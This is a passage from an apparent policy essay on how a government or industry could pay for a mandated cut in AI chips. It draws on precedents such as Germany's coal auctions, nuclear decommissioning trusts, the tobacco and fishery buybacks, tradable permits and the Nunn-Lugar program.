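Where the law allows it, the government can weaken holdouts by threatening to take unsold chips without payment. If E thought it had a 50% chance of losing its chips for nothing, it would accept any price above $11,000 each. The lower price shifts part of the loss back to the owners.

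Owners have chips of different quality, so the government would do better to compare bids by price per unit of computing capacity than by price per chip. An old chip might cost $6,000 and have a third of the capacity of a new chip that costs $15,000. Buying three old chips to remove the same capacity would cost $18,000, so the new chip is the better purchase.

### Britain's payment to slave owners

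Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 provided £20 million for slave owners, about 40% of the government's spending that year according to HM Treasury (2018). The people they had enslaved received nothing. History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024) explains the payment as a way to appease the pro-slavery lobby. The Act also gave the owners labor by forcing most of the people it claimed to free to keep working without pay as "apprentices" until that system ended in 1838.

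Slave owners claimed compensation on forms that sorted enslaved people by their work and estimated their cash value. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* warns that these claims may have been far from the truth, since owners filled in the forms to get money. One colonial official complained that the sum would not cover mortgaged estates, and lenders to neoclouds could face a similar problem. The government borrowed the £20 million, later merged the debt into other bonds and repaid the last of them in 2015, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*.

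Parliament's compensation of slave owners is a fairly close political comparison with buying chips, because it used public money to overcome the resistance of powerful owners. The moral comparison fails because chips are lawful property, while nobody can rightfully own another person. The slave owners had no just claim to compensation, and Parliament ignored the much stronger claim of the people they had enslaved. The case shows that compensation goes to the legal owner unless lawmakers decide otherwise, and that someone the law leaves out may have a stronger claim.

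### Australia's gun buyback

After a mass shooting at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australia's governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to pay people who surrendered them. Parliament raised the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year, which was expected to bring in about A$500 million. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun. The federal government gave the states a further A$57 million to run the scheme.

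Officials estimated that there were about 1.5 million relevant guns, which would mean the scheme collected fewer than half, but the estimate was unreliable. They never set a target, and the Australian National Audit Office found that this made it difficult to judge the scheme's success.

People also handed in machine guns, rocket launchers and other weapons that were already illegal before the new ban. The 1996 law did not cover payment for these, but a federal office told the states that it would reimburse them anyway. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a dealer in Tasmania claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. At least A$7.5 million went on items outside the law, which Parliament then had to amend. This is encouraging for Krueger's buyback, because an amnesty and an offer of money brought in weapons that the authorities had not planned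 for. But vague rules can be expensive, so a chip buyback would need to define in advance whether broken chips, spare boards and old graphics cards qualify.

Australia now has more than 4 million guns, more than it had in 1996, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*. The 1996 ban left many types legal, and people kept buying them. A second buyback covers newly restricted guns and those above new ownership limits, and New South Wales is scheduled to start first, on November 2, 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme*. Similarly, a government that bought half the country's chips but let factories keep selling new ones could soon have to pay again. Krueger would avoid this by closing the factories, which would cost much more.

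### Germany's coal phase-out

Germany's 2020 coal law used reverse auctions to close plants that burn hard coal and negotiated payments for most plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. In the auctions, owners submitted sealed bids per megawatt of capacity, and the government paid each winner the amount it had bid. The highest bid allowed fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the seventh, which gave owners a reason to sell early. From the fifth round, the regulator could make up any shortage of bids by ordering the oldest plants to stop burning coal, with no compensation for their owners.

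Germany's first auction to close coal plants attracted plenty of competition. Winners asked for an average of €66,259 per megawatt and a total of €317 million, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*. The third auction attracted too few bids, so every bidder won, including one that asked for the maximum of €155,000 per megawatt, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Even so, the Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) puts the cost of the first five rounds at only about €700 million for 10 gigawatts of capacity. In the last round, bids covered only about half the capacity the regulator wanted, so the regulator ordered a large plant to stop burning coal without compensation, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of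 final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

Some plants less than ten years old closed under the auctions while older, less efficient ones stayed open, because the regulator ranked bids by the cost of each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. That ranking favored closing modern plants that ran for many hours. Scott and colleagues also think some owners may have kept loss-making plants running in the hope of payment. Chip owners could do the same with obsolete hardware. Ranking bids by computing capacity would probably remove newer chips first too, but a government worried about the most advanced AI might welcome that.

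Germany did not auction the large lignite plants because two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90% of lignite capacity and because the plants depended on nearby mines. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, a total of €4.35 billion. Critics thought this was far too much. Greenpeace obtained the government's formula through an information request and commissioned the energy think tank Ember to check it. Ember's *Germany's flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021) arrives at €343 million by using more recent power and carbon prices, assuming that closure would save some fixed costs, and allowing three years of lost profits instead of four or five. Each change alone would have cut the total to between €2.1 billion and €2.8 billion.

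The energy ministry replied that the sum resulted from intense negotiations, not from the formula alone, according to Clean Energy Wire's *NGOs obtain govt calculations for coal exit compensations*. The ministry said the money would also secure the restoration of the mines and that the companies had given up future legal claims. The European Commission also had doubts about Germany's calculation, which assumed that without the law the plants could have run for another 48 to 70 years.

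The average wholesale price of electricity in Germany then rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A new calculation for the government put the present value of RWE's lost profits at about €2.2 billion for eight units alone, compared with €1.7 billion for the compensation. RWE also agreed to finish closing its lignite plants in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. The Commission approved the payment in December 2023. The environmental law group ClientEarth objected that paying for profits already lost would not make any plant close sooner.

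Ember's criticism was reasonable at 2020 prices, but the payment looks modest at 2022 prices. LEAG's final deal handles this uncertainty better. It provides about €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers, while up to €550 million more depends on conditions, according to Nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out*. A formula will determine the lost profits when the plants close, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. A similar formula would suit chips, whose future value is also hard to predict.

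Srivastav and Zaehringer conclude that auctions do not work when a few companies own most of the plants. The US government might therefore need to negotiate with the hyperscalers and hold auctions for smaller owners. Germany also had advantages that a chip buyout would lack. Power stations are impossible to hide, and the country gave itself until 2038 to close its plants. Most of today's AI chips would wear out or become obsolete long before a deadline that distant.

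### When taxpayers own part of the company

In June 2026, politicians in Washington discussed government stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest ones, payable in shares to a public fund. President Trump was interested in voluntary stakes. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had pitched the idea to officials before Sanders announced his bill. The Cato Institute estimated that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies.

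With these stakes, taxpayers would both fund a buyout and receive part of the payment. Suppose the government owns 10% of a company and orders it to destroy chips worth $1 billion. If the government pays nothing, taxpayers lose $100 million through their shares. If it pays in full, the shares keep their value but taxpayers spend $1 billion, so compensation costs them an extra $900 million. With a 50% stake, they would lose $500 million without compensation and $1 billion with it. A larger stake therefore reduces the extra cost of compensating private shareholders and increases what taxpayers lose if the government pays nothing.

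A stake would also partly answer Kaplow's point about windfalls, since the public would share in the gains. But it would give the government a reason to avoid a cut. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would gain from helping the company grow. If a cut halved the company's share price by ending hopes of growth, the stake would lose $30 billion, even if the government had paid the full market price for every chip.

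The public might not own shares in the company that receives the payment. The stakes under discussion were in developers such as OpenAI, which rents computing capacity from other companies. If the government bought the chips OpenAI rents, the payment would go to the cloud company that owns them, and the public's OpenAI shares could lose value because OpenAI could no longer use the chips.

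## The case for making the AI industry fund its own reduction

The government could pay owners who give up chips and collect the cost from the rest of the AI industry instead of using public money. The industry as a whole built the stock of chips that would make a cut necessary, and it keeps the profits, but how much any one company loses may depend on luck. For example, a neocloud that gave up chips it had rented out for drug research would receive a payment funded partly by a developer that kept its chips and went on training advanced models.

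The money could flow in four ways.

| Instrument | Who pays | When they pay | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond or trust fund | The owner of each data center | Before it opens, or in installments while it runs | Whoever clears the site or has a claim on the owner |
| Levy on new chips | Chipmakers or their customers | At each sale | A common fund, which pays owners who give up chips |
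| Charge on remaining chips | Owners who keep chips | After the cut | Owners who gave up chips, or the lender that paid them |
| Tradable permits | Owners who cut less | At the time of the cut | Owners who cut more |

### Money set aside in advance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor owners to show they will have the money to dismantle their plants and clean up the radioactivity. The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* lets an owner deposit the full amount before the reactor starts, build up a fund while it runs, or buy a guarantee. Deposits go into an account outside the owner's control.

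At the end of 2024, nuclear decommissioning trust funds held about $84 billion for 94 operating reactors and $11.5 billion for 23 closed ones, according to the NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (2026). The total of $95.5 billion is close to the expected cost, which NISA Investment Advisors' *2024 Nuclear Decommissioning Trust Survey* (2025) puts at a little over $90 billion. Known misuse is tiny by comparison; the American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025) describes four violations in which $266,000 went to unrelated work.

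Reactors run for decades, which gives their decommissioning funds time to grow. The main type of trust earned an average of 6.9% a year after tax over 31 years, according to NISA Investment Advisors. At that rate, $100 million becomes about $1.4 billion in 40 years but only $131 million in four, and four years is a large part of an AI chip's life. When a reactor closes early and its fund is short, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner has to make up the difference. An order to give up chips would create many such shortfalls at once.

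Reactor trusts also pay only for cleanup, whereas most of the loss from giving up chips would be the chips' value. A company that put $16,000 per chip into a trust and got it back after surrendering the chip would have compensated itself. The trust would still protect others if the company went bankrupt, because the money could pay for disposal and for what the company owed its landlord or power utility. But to compensate owners, companies would have to pool their deposits.

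### When the guarantor goes bankrupt

Coal mining shows how such guarantees can fail. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post bonds that pay for the work if they do not. Federal and state agencies held about $10.2 billion in these guarantees in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) by GAO, Congress's audit office. But states may accept a self-bond, which is only the company's own promise to pay. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* found that companies in bankruptcy had issued $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion in outstanding self-bonds. GAO asked Congress to end self-bonding. A 2024 bill to do so did not pass, and a new one went to a House committee in May, according to LegiScan's *Coal Cleanup Taxpayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026).

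West Virginia tried pooling by letting mining companies post smaller bonds if they also paid a tax on the coal they produced into a common fund. State auditors found in 2021 that the bonds would cover less than 10% of clean-up costs. ProPublica reported that by late 2023 the fund for restoring land was down to $15 million, and that the state's top regulator thought a single large bankruptcy could empty it. A draft study for the state projected that the program would stay solvent through 2043, but its author acknowledged that the state had not supplied all the data he needed.

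The tax brings in less as the coal industry shrinks, which is also when more companies fail and leave their mines to the fund. A common fund for AI chips would have the same weakness. Money that companies have already deposited is safer. In Pennsylvania, 70 fully funded mining trusts held $349 million in January 2026, above their target of $271 million, according to Pennsylvania DEP's *Bureau of Mining Programs January 22, 2026 Update* (2026). Seven others had only $55.7 million of the $129 million they needed.

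### Who clears up an abandoned data center

Some American communities already want guarantees from data center owners because they fear the AI boom will end and leave huge empty buildings. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* argues that states should require a clean-up plan and financial security before construction, as they do for oil wells. A former campaigner for mine restoration, writing for ReImagine Appalachia, worries that today's data centers will be abandoned industrial sites within a decade.

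Few places have rules for decommissioning data centers. Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, gives owners twelve months to dismantle a data center after its useful life ends and makes them post a bond for the work. Columbia Law School identifies Smithfield Township, also in Pennsylvania, as another place with such rules. In Prince William County, Virginia, the chair of the board of supervisors called for a decommissioning policy in June, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William Chair Advances Data Center Decommissioning Framework* (2026). A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) would require a plan and a bond before a data center opens, and a Michigan bill addresses dismantling and cleaning up sites, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 6142* (2026).

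Such security is still rare for ordinary commercial buildings, according to the law firm Taft's *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development*. It is more common in energy. Texas, for example, extended its rules for wind and solar farms to battery sites in 2025 (Energy-Storage.news, *Texas governor Greg Abbott signs law establishing decommissioning procedures for BESS*, 2025). In *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations*, Weinschenk (2026) counted hundreds of data center bills in more than 25 states and expected few to pass.

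Rules on electricity costs are further along. States set most of the terms on which US utilities sell power to their customers, and in 2025 Ohio approved special terms for data centers of at least 25 megawatts. Owners must pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, while they build up their demand and for at least eight years afterward. Those who leave early must reimburse the cost of the grid work or pay an exit fee, and those with weak credit must post a guarantee. The Vermont Legislature's *H.727* (2026), which both houses passed, requires contracts of at least ten years with minimum payments and collateral.

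These contracts would raise the cost of a mandatory cut for the operator. Suppose a site has reserved 100 megawatts and must pay for at least 85% of that. After giving up half its chips, it might use 50 megawatts and still pay for 85. The contract would protect the utility's other customers, but if a fund paid only for chips, the operator would have to pay for the 35 megawatts it no longer used.

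### A levy on new chips

The largest precedent for an industry levy comes from tobacco. For about 65 years, the US government supported tobacco prices and limited production through quotas, which their owners could use or lease to other farmers. A 2004 law ended the system and gave quota owners $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound, in ten yearly payments. The Congressional Research Service (2005) put the total at about $9.6 billion. Tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the payments through a levy, which federal regulations cap at $10.14 billion (eCFR, *2005-2014 Tobacco Transition Program*, 2005), leaving about $540 million for other costs. Cigarette companies paid 96% of the levy in the first year.

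The law required each year's levy to cover that year's payments, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). If sales fell, the levy on each cigarette would have to rise. Farmers who wanted their money sooner could sell their claims to a bank at a discount. At a 5% return for the bank, a claim to $1,000 in ten yearly payments would sell for about $770.

A chip levy would be harder to collect than the levy that funded the tobacco buyout. The tobacco buyout removed a limit on production. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes, and farmers who took the money could keep planting tobacco, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. A chip buyout would impose a limit on production and so shrink the sales that fund it.

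The levy has an advantage over a taxpayer-funded buyout because it works like an insurance premium. In the earlier example, a promised refund led a company to invest 100 in chips despite a 30% chance of a ban. If the company also had to pay a levy of 30, the average cost of that refund, it would spend 130 and expect 121 back, so it would not invest, just as it would not without compensation. But nobody knows the real chance of a ban, so the government would have to guess the right levy.

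Even if the guess were correct, the fund would have collected only 30% of what it owed after a general ban. A smaller levy would leave it with much less. Suppose the industry buys 1 million chips a year at $30,000 each and pays a 5% levy, which raises $1.5 billion a year. After two years, the government orders owners to destroy half of the 2 million chips, which are now worth $16,000 each. The fund owes $16 billion but has only $3 billion. Covering the full amount would have required a levy of about 27%.

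The fund's investments could also lose value just when it needed the money. Reactor trusts hold about $55 billion in shares, and the S&P 500 is a common benchmark for them, according to NISA Investment Advisors. Callan (2025), an investment consultancy, found that the trusts went from covering 82.5% of expected costs to almost 100% in two years, largely because share prices rose. But Nvidia and several hyperscalers are among the largest companies in the S&P 500. If a $10 billion chip fund held $6 billion in shares, including $2 billion in companies that depend on AI, and a cut halved the price of the AI-dependent shares, the fund would lose $1 billion as the claims came in.

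Existing rules only partly guard against this. The NRC bars some reactor trusts from buying securities of any reactor owner, or mutual funds with at least half their money in such companies. A separate federal rule in the eCFR bars a trust from holding securities of the utility it serves, except through index or mutual funds. A chip fund would need a stricter rule, and would do better to hold short-term government bonds, even though they usually earn less.

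### A charge on the chips that remain

If the fund is short when the order comes, the government could lend it the difference and collect repayment from the owners who still have chips. Those owners may be able to pay, because scarcity could make their chips more valuable. The United States has used this method to reduce a fishing fleet.

In 2000, the government declared the West Coast groundfish fishery, which catches fish that live near the sea floor, an economic disaster. The fishery had too many boats for the fish available. In 2003, the government invited trawler owners to bid in a reverse auction, and the remaining fishermen would repay most of the cost if they approved the fee in a referendum (Federal Register, 2003). Owners asked for a total of $59.8 million. Officials ranked the bids as a percentage of each boat's past revenue and accepted the lowest ones (Federal Register, 2004).

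The government paid $45,662,471 to remove 91 boats and 239 permits, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. Congress contributed $10 million, and the remaining $35,662,471 matches the original loan in NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023).

Repayment went badly at first. The loan carried 6.95% interest over 30 years, and the groundfish boats paid 5% of what their catch sold for (California Ocean Protection Council, 2014). Interest started in March 2004, but the government did not set up a way to repay until September 2005. The delay added $3.8 million (Saving Seafood, 2020). By June 2017, the groundfish trawlers had paid $29.8 million on their $28.4 million share of the loan and still owed $24.2 million (Parker, 2017, *BuyBack Program for Non-Whiting Trawl Fleet Continues to Generate Excessive Costs*).

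In 2020, under a federal spending law, the government cut the principal by $5.9 million. Together with the original $10 million, this brought taxpayers' share to $15.9 million, or about 35% of the purchase price. Trawl fishermen still owed $9.8 million in March 2023. Crab and shrimp fishermen, who had much smaller loans, had finished paying by 2017.

For chips, the size of the charge would depend on the share removed. If the government removed half the chips and paid $16,000 for each, it would have to collect $16,000 for each remaining chip, which is the chip's entire value unless scarcity has raised it. If it removed 90%, each remaining chip would have to cover nine removed ones, and the charge would be $144,000. If it removed them all, as Krueger suggests, there would be no remaining chips to charge for.

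Owners would also have to repay much faster than the fishermen, within the few years their chips last. The government could extend the charge to replacement chips, if it allowed any.

The charge also wouldn't help if every company had to give up the same share of identical chips. If that share were half, a company with 100 chips would lose 50, receive 50 payments and owe 50 charges of the same size, leaving it with no net compensation. The charge transfers money between companies only when some give up proportionally more than others.

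### Permits that owners can trade

With tradable permits, companies can decide among themselves who gives up more chips. The government chooses how many chips may remain and issues a permit for each. Owners must destroy any chip they have no permit for, but they can buy permits from one another. The EU's carbon market applies the same idea to greenhouse gases.

Suppose companies X and Y own 100 chips each and the government caps the total at 100. A chip is worth $10,000 to X and $20,000 to Y. If each company gets 50 free permits, X will sell a permit for anything above $10,000 and Y will pay anything below $20,000. If they agree on $15,000, X sells all 50 permits for $750,000 and destroys its 100 chips, while Y keeps all of its own. Each is $250,000 better off than if both had destroyed half their chips, though both are worse off than before the cut.

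If the government auctions the permits instead, Y outbids X for all 100. With the price set at the highest losing bid, Y pays $10,000 for each, or $1 million. X gets nothing unless the government passes the money on. X's chips were worth $1 million, so the government could use the auction revenue to compensate X in full without using taxes.

| Rule | X ends with | Y ends with | Government keeps | Total |
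|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | $1 million | $2 million | 0 | $3 million |
| Each destroys half, no trading | $500,000 | $1 million | 0 | $1.5 million |
| Free permits, traded at $15,000 | $750,000 | $1.25 million | 0 | $2 million |
| Auction, government keeps the money | 0 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Auction, money goes to X | $1 million | $1 million | 0 | $2 million |

Trading reduces the total loss from $1.5 million to $1 million, because only the less valuable chips are decommissioned. How the government issues the permits determines who bears the remaining loss. In the last row, Y bears all of it despite keeping every chip.

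The highest bidder may be a developer training the most advanced models, the work that supporters of a cut most want to slow. A hyperscaler might also buy extra permits to keep chips from a rival. The government could limit how many permits one company may hold, but a strict limit would block some of the trades that reduce the loss. If the government gave out free permits in proportion to chips owned, it would also need an early cut-off date for counting chips. Otherwise, companies expecting the scheme would buy more chips before it began.

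Owners of free permits can also come to see them as property and expect compensation for losing them. Tobacco quotas were permits of this kind, and by 2004 some belonged to absentee landlords who leased them to farmers. When Congress abolished the quotas, those landlords received compensation for the rent they would lose. A government that gave away permanent chip permits and later wanted a lower cap could face the same demand, so permits that expire each year would be wiser.

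## The case for countries paying each other: Nunn-Lugar and its relatives

An industry levy moves money between companies in one country, but under an international cut in AI chips, some countries would also lose more than others. A country that badly wants the cut could offer another country a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that makes an agreement acceptable. If chips abroad endanger its own people, it has a self-interested reason to pay for their removal.

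The United States applied this reasoning to weapons in former Soviet states, paying to dismantle them through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, also called Nunn-Lugar. Defense Secretary William Perry described the program as "defense by other means." Woolf (2001), in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, puts its budget in its first decade at roughly $300 million to $475 million a year. Removing some of these weapons looked cheap compared with the roughly $8 billion a year the United States was spending to maintain and operate its own strategic nuclear forces, which existed to deter them.

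### Equipment and services instead of cash

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear weapons. That November, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure, transport and destroy Soviet weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The Soviet Union dissolved the next month, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

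Each recipient signed an umbrella agreement that gave legal protection to Americans working on the projects and set customs rules for their equipment. A further agreement for each project set out the American contribution and what each side had to do. The Pentagon then hired American companies to deliver the equipment and services. Early deliveries included armored blankets to protect warheads in transit, storage containers and safer rail cars. Later projects eliminated missiles, silos, bombers and submarines.

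Some members of Congress still thought the aid was subsidizing the Russian military. Representative Gerald Solomon argued that it was "freeing up other money" that Russia could spend on new missiles. Nunn replied that Russia received equipment and know-how, which it could not convert into cash for other defense programs. His reply addresses theft and misuse but not Solomon's point. If Russia would otherwise have scrapped the old missiles at its own expense, even free equipment saved it money.

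The dispute therefore depends on what Russia would have done without help. Supporters thought it would have built new weapons anyway and neglected the old ones. But Woolf notes that Russia had eliminated many weapons under the START treaty before much aid arrived. In 1995, Congress's audit office found that the material impact of the dismantling aid delivered by then had generally been limited. The Clinton administration answered that this measure left out how promised aid had influenced political decisions, especially in the three smaller nuclear states.

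Solomon's objection would be stronger for chips if the payer paid their full value. Suppose a country is about to retire 10,000 old chips, and another government pays it $16,000 for each. The $160 million would buy more than 5,000 new chips at $30,000 each. If the payer only sent a crew to shred the old chips, the country would save no more than the cost of disposal. A payer that also wants to compensate owners should pay only for chips that would otherwise stay in use, and only if the agreement also limits new purchases.

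The program started slowly. Russia signed its umbrella agreement in June 1992, but Ukraine did not sign until October 1993 and Kazakhstan until that December. After three years, the Pentagon had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided, and its authority to spend $329 million had expired. A missile silo is still worth destroying after a three-year delay, but such a delay would do more harm in a chip program, so its contracts and inspectors would need to be ready before decommissioning began.

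Congress also wanted proof that the money was well spent. Auditors reported in 1994 that nobody had yet examined how recipients were using the aid, and regular audits began soon afterward. Each year, the president had to certify that every recipient was committed to conditions such as investing its own money, obeying arms control agreements and respecting human rights. Belarus lost its certification for 1998 because of human rights abuses. In 2002, doubts about Russia's compliance on chemical and biological weapons threatened the nuclear work until Congress allowed a waiver, according to the National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*. That report, by a joint US-Russian committee, recommended that Congress repeal the conditions or let the president waive them permanently.

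### What the money bought

By May 2013, the program had deactivated 7,616 warheads, or 82% of its target for 2018, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). It had also destroyed 926 intercontinental missiles, 498 missile silos, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. Deactivating a warhead meant taking it out of service. Russia insisted on dismantling its warheads itself, and critics complained in the 1990s that the program had not led to a single verified dismantling. The missile and silo counts are better evidence of destruction than the warhead count.

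Eliminating these missiles, bombers and submarines cost the United States about $2.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service attributes $1.77 billion of this to Russia, $594 million to Ukraine, $65 million to Kazakhstan and $3 million to Belarus. Adding its figures for warhead transport, secure storage and the Energy Department's work on nuclear materials brings the nuclear total to roughly $10.6 billion by 2015, though some of that went to countries outside the former Soviet Union. This total excludes spending on chemical and biological projects.

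The program also tried to keep weapons experts from selling their knowledge. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says more than 22,000 former weapons scientists received civilian work. Auditors found in 1995 that some scientists who received grants for this work might still be working for weapons institutes. The State Department replied that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' income, not replace their jobs. Similar grants would be much less attractive to AI researchers, because private companies pay them so well.

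### Why Russia let the arrangement lapse

The 1992 umbrella agreement made Russia solely liable for any damage from the projects. Brubaker and Spector (2003), in *Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia*, explain why Washington insisted on this. Without an aid program, an accident at a Russian nuclear plant might cause the United States $50 million of uncompensated damage. If the United States had helped with the plant's safety and had to share liability, it could owe billions.

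Russia reasonably objected that an American contractor might install faulty equipment or make a mistake that Russian officials could not prevent. Making Russia solely liable also did not protect victims, because a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could cost as much as $100 billion, and a government that needed the aid was unlikely to be able to pay that much.

Russia resisted the same terms in later agreements. The dispute delayed a plan for each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. The Arms Control Association reported that the dispute held up construction of a plant in Russia and, with it, the matching plant in the United States. The two governments eventually signed a protocol on liability, according to the NNSA, the US nuclear security agency.

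Taxes and site visits caused smaller disputes. The United States would not let Russia tax American aid, but Russian officials required a separate exemption certificate for each transaction, even for monthly phone and electricity bills. American officials had to visit sites to check how recipients used the equipment. Russia wanted comparable access to American sites, and its paperwork for an American visit could take 45 days.

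In October 2012, Russia rejected an American proposal to renew the agreement. By then it could afford the work, and it disliked giving Americans access to military sites without getting similar access in return. *U.S. Nuclear Security Efforts in Russia Stalled Amid Ongoing Ukraine Crisis* (Guarino, 2014) reported that Russia also no longer wanted to protect the United States and its contractors from nearly all liability. When the agreement expired in June 2013, joint work on missiles, bombers and chemical weapons stopped. Other nuclear security work continued under a narrower agreement, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022) reports that cooperation was suspended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

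Destroying chips carries no risk of a nuclear accident, so liability should be easier to settle. Disputes would more likely concern damaged buildings, lost customer data or stolen trade secrets. Access could be just as hard to agree on, since a data center may serve both an army and ordinary businesses.

### Warheads turned into reactor fuel

In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy power-plant fuel that Russia would make by diluting uranium from its warheads. The agreement covered 500 tonnes of weapons uranium over 20 years, enough for about 20,000 warheads. In *Looking Back*, former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov contrast the purchase with Nunn-Lugar aid, describing it as a commercial deal that benefited both sides.

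Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons designers want about 90%, while most power plants use 4 to 5%. Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with a much larger amount of uranium enriched to 1.5%. By 2000, they were turning 30 tonnes of weapons uranium into 900 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium each year. If the original uranium was 90% enriched, the mixture held about 40 tonnes of uranium-235, or 4.5%. American inspectors, and later remote instruments, measured the flow and enrichment in the two pipes carrying the ingredients in and the one carrying the mixture out.

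Buyers of enriched uranium pay for both the natural uranium used to make it and the work of enriching it. The American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), was at first supposed to pay Russia for both. But when Congress privatized USEC in 1996, it also restricted sales of the natural uranium on the US market, and USEC could no longer pay Russia for the natural uranium. Deliveries stopped for more than six months, and the deal nearly collapsed.

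In March 1999, the governments agreed that USEC would pay only for the enrichment work and would give Russia an equal amount of natural uranium. Three Western companies took an option to buy that uranium from Russia, and deliveries resumed in August.

GAO found that USEC paid about $1.6 billion between June 1995 and October 2000 for fuel made from about 103 tonnes of weapons uranium. At that rate, the program's full 500 tonnes would cost $7.8 billion, close to the $8 billion given in *Megatons to Megawatts* by Centrus, USEC's successor. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's total revenue as high as $17 billion, about $13 billion of which went to the treasury. Much of the difference probably comes from the natural uranium that Russia sold separately.

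USEC recovered its payments by selling the fuel to American power companies. Centrus says the program cost taxpayers nothing. That is nearly true of the fuel contract, but Congress also provided $325 million in 1998 to buy natural uranium that had piled up during the dispute. For almost 20 years, the deal supplied about half the fuel for US nuclear plants, enough to generate about a tenth of the country's electricity.

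Some Russian critics claimed the uranium was worth about ten times what their government had sold it for, and a nationalist party wanted to withdraw from the deal. Parliament refused after officials testified in 1999 that Russia had plenty of weapons uranium left and its nuclear industry needed the money. The proceeds that year made up almost 3% of federal revenue. Russia completed the deal in 2013 but did not extend it, because it wanted its remaining surplus for its own power industry.

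Diluted uranium is valuable but no longer usable in a bomb. Shredded chips are scrap, so the same financing would work only if the chips were kept for supervised use. Even then, supervision would be easier to undo than dilution, which takes an enrichment plant and a lot of time to reverse. Someone who seized a supervised data center could return its chips to forbidden work very quickly.

### Ukraine's settlement

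Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. It agreed in 1992 to give them up, then hesitated, partly over the cost of eliminating the missiles and bases. Woolf reports that the Clinton administration credited its promise of aid with persuading Ukraine to go ahead. Very little of the money had arrived by then, so the promise must have mattered more than the equipment.

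In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled the terms. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, which would send back fuel for Ukrainian power plants as payment for the uranium in them. Russia also wrote off some of Ukraine's oil and gas debt. The United States advanced Russia $60 million against the uranium purchase so that fuel deliveries could start, and it paid for dismantling in Ukraine. Some of that aid built homes for retiring officers, because Ukrainian law did not allow the army to disband a unit without housing them. Congress later banned such spending, and some members said the money should house American veterans instead.

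In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum and promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They agreed to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments and to go to the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

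Russia broke its promise by annexing Crimea in 2014 and again by launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many Ukrainians now consider the settlement a mistake. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had warned in 1993 that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to deter Russia, and Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to give them up. But Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the terms, argues that keeping the weapons would have isolated Ukraine from the West, and Ukraine would also have had to build an expensive industry to maintain them.

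The fuel, debt relief and dismantling aid arrived. Ukraine could match its shipments of warheads against deliveries of fuel and stop if Russia stopped. It had no similar way to enforce the security assurances, which it needed most after the warheads were gone. A country giving up chips could likewise insist on payment with each shipment, but it would have little reason to trust a rival to keep its promises years later.

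### The fund that paid factories to stop making CFCs

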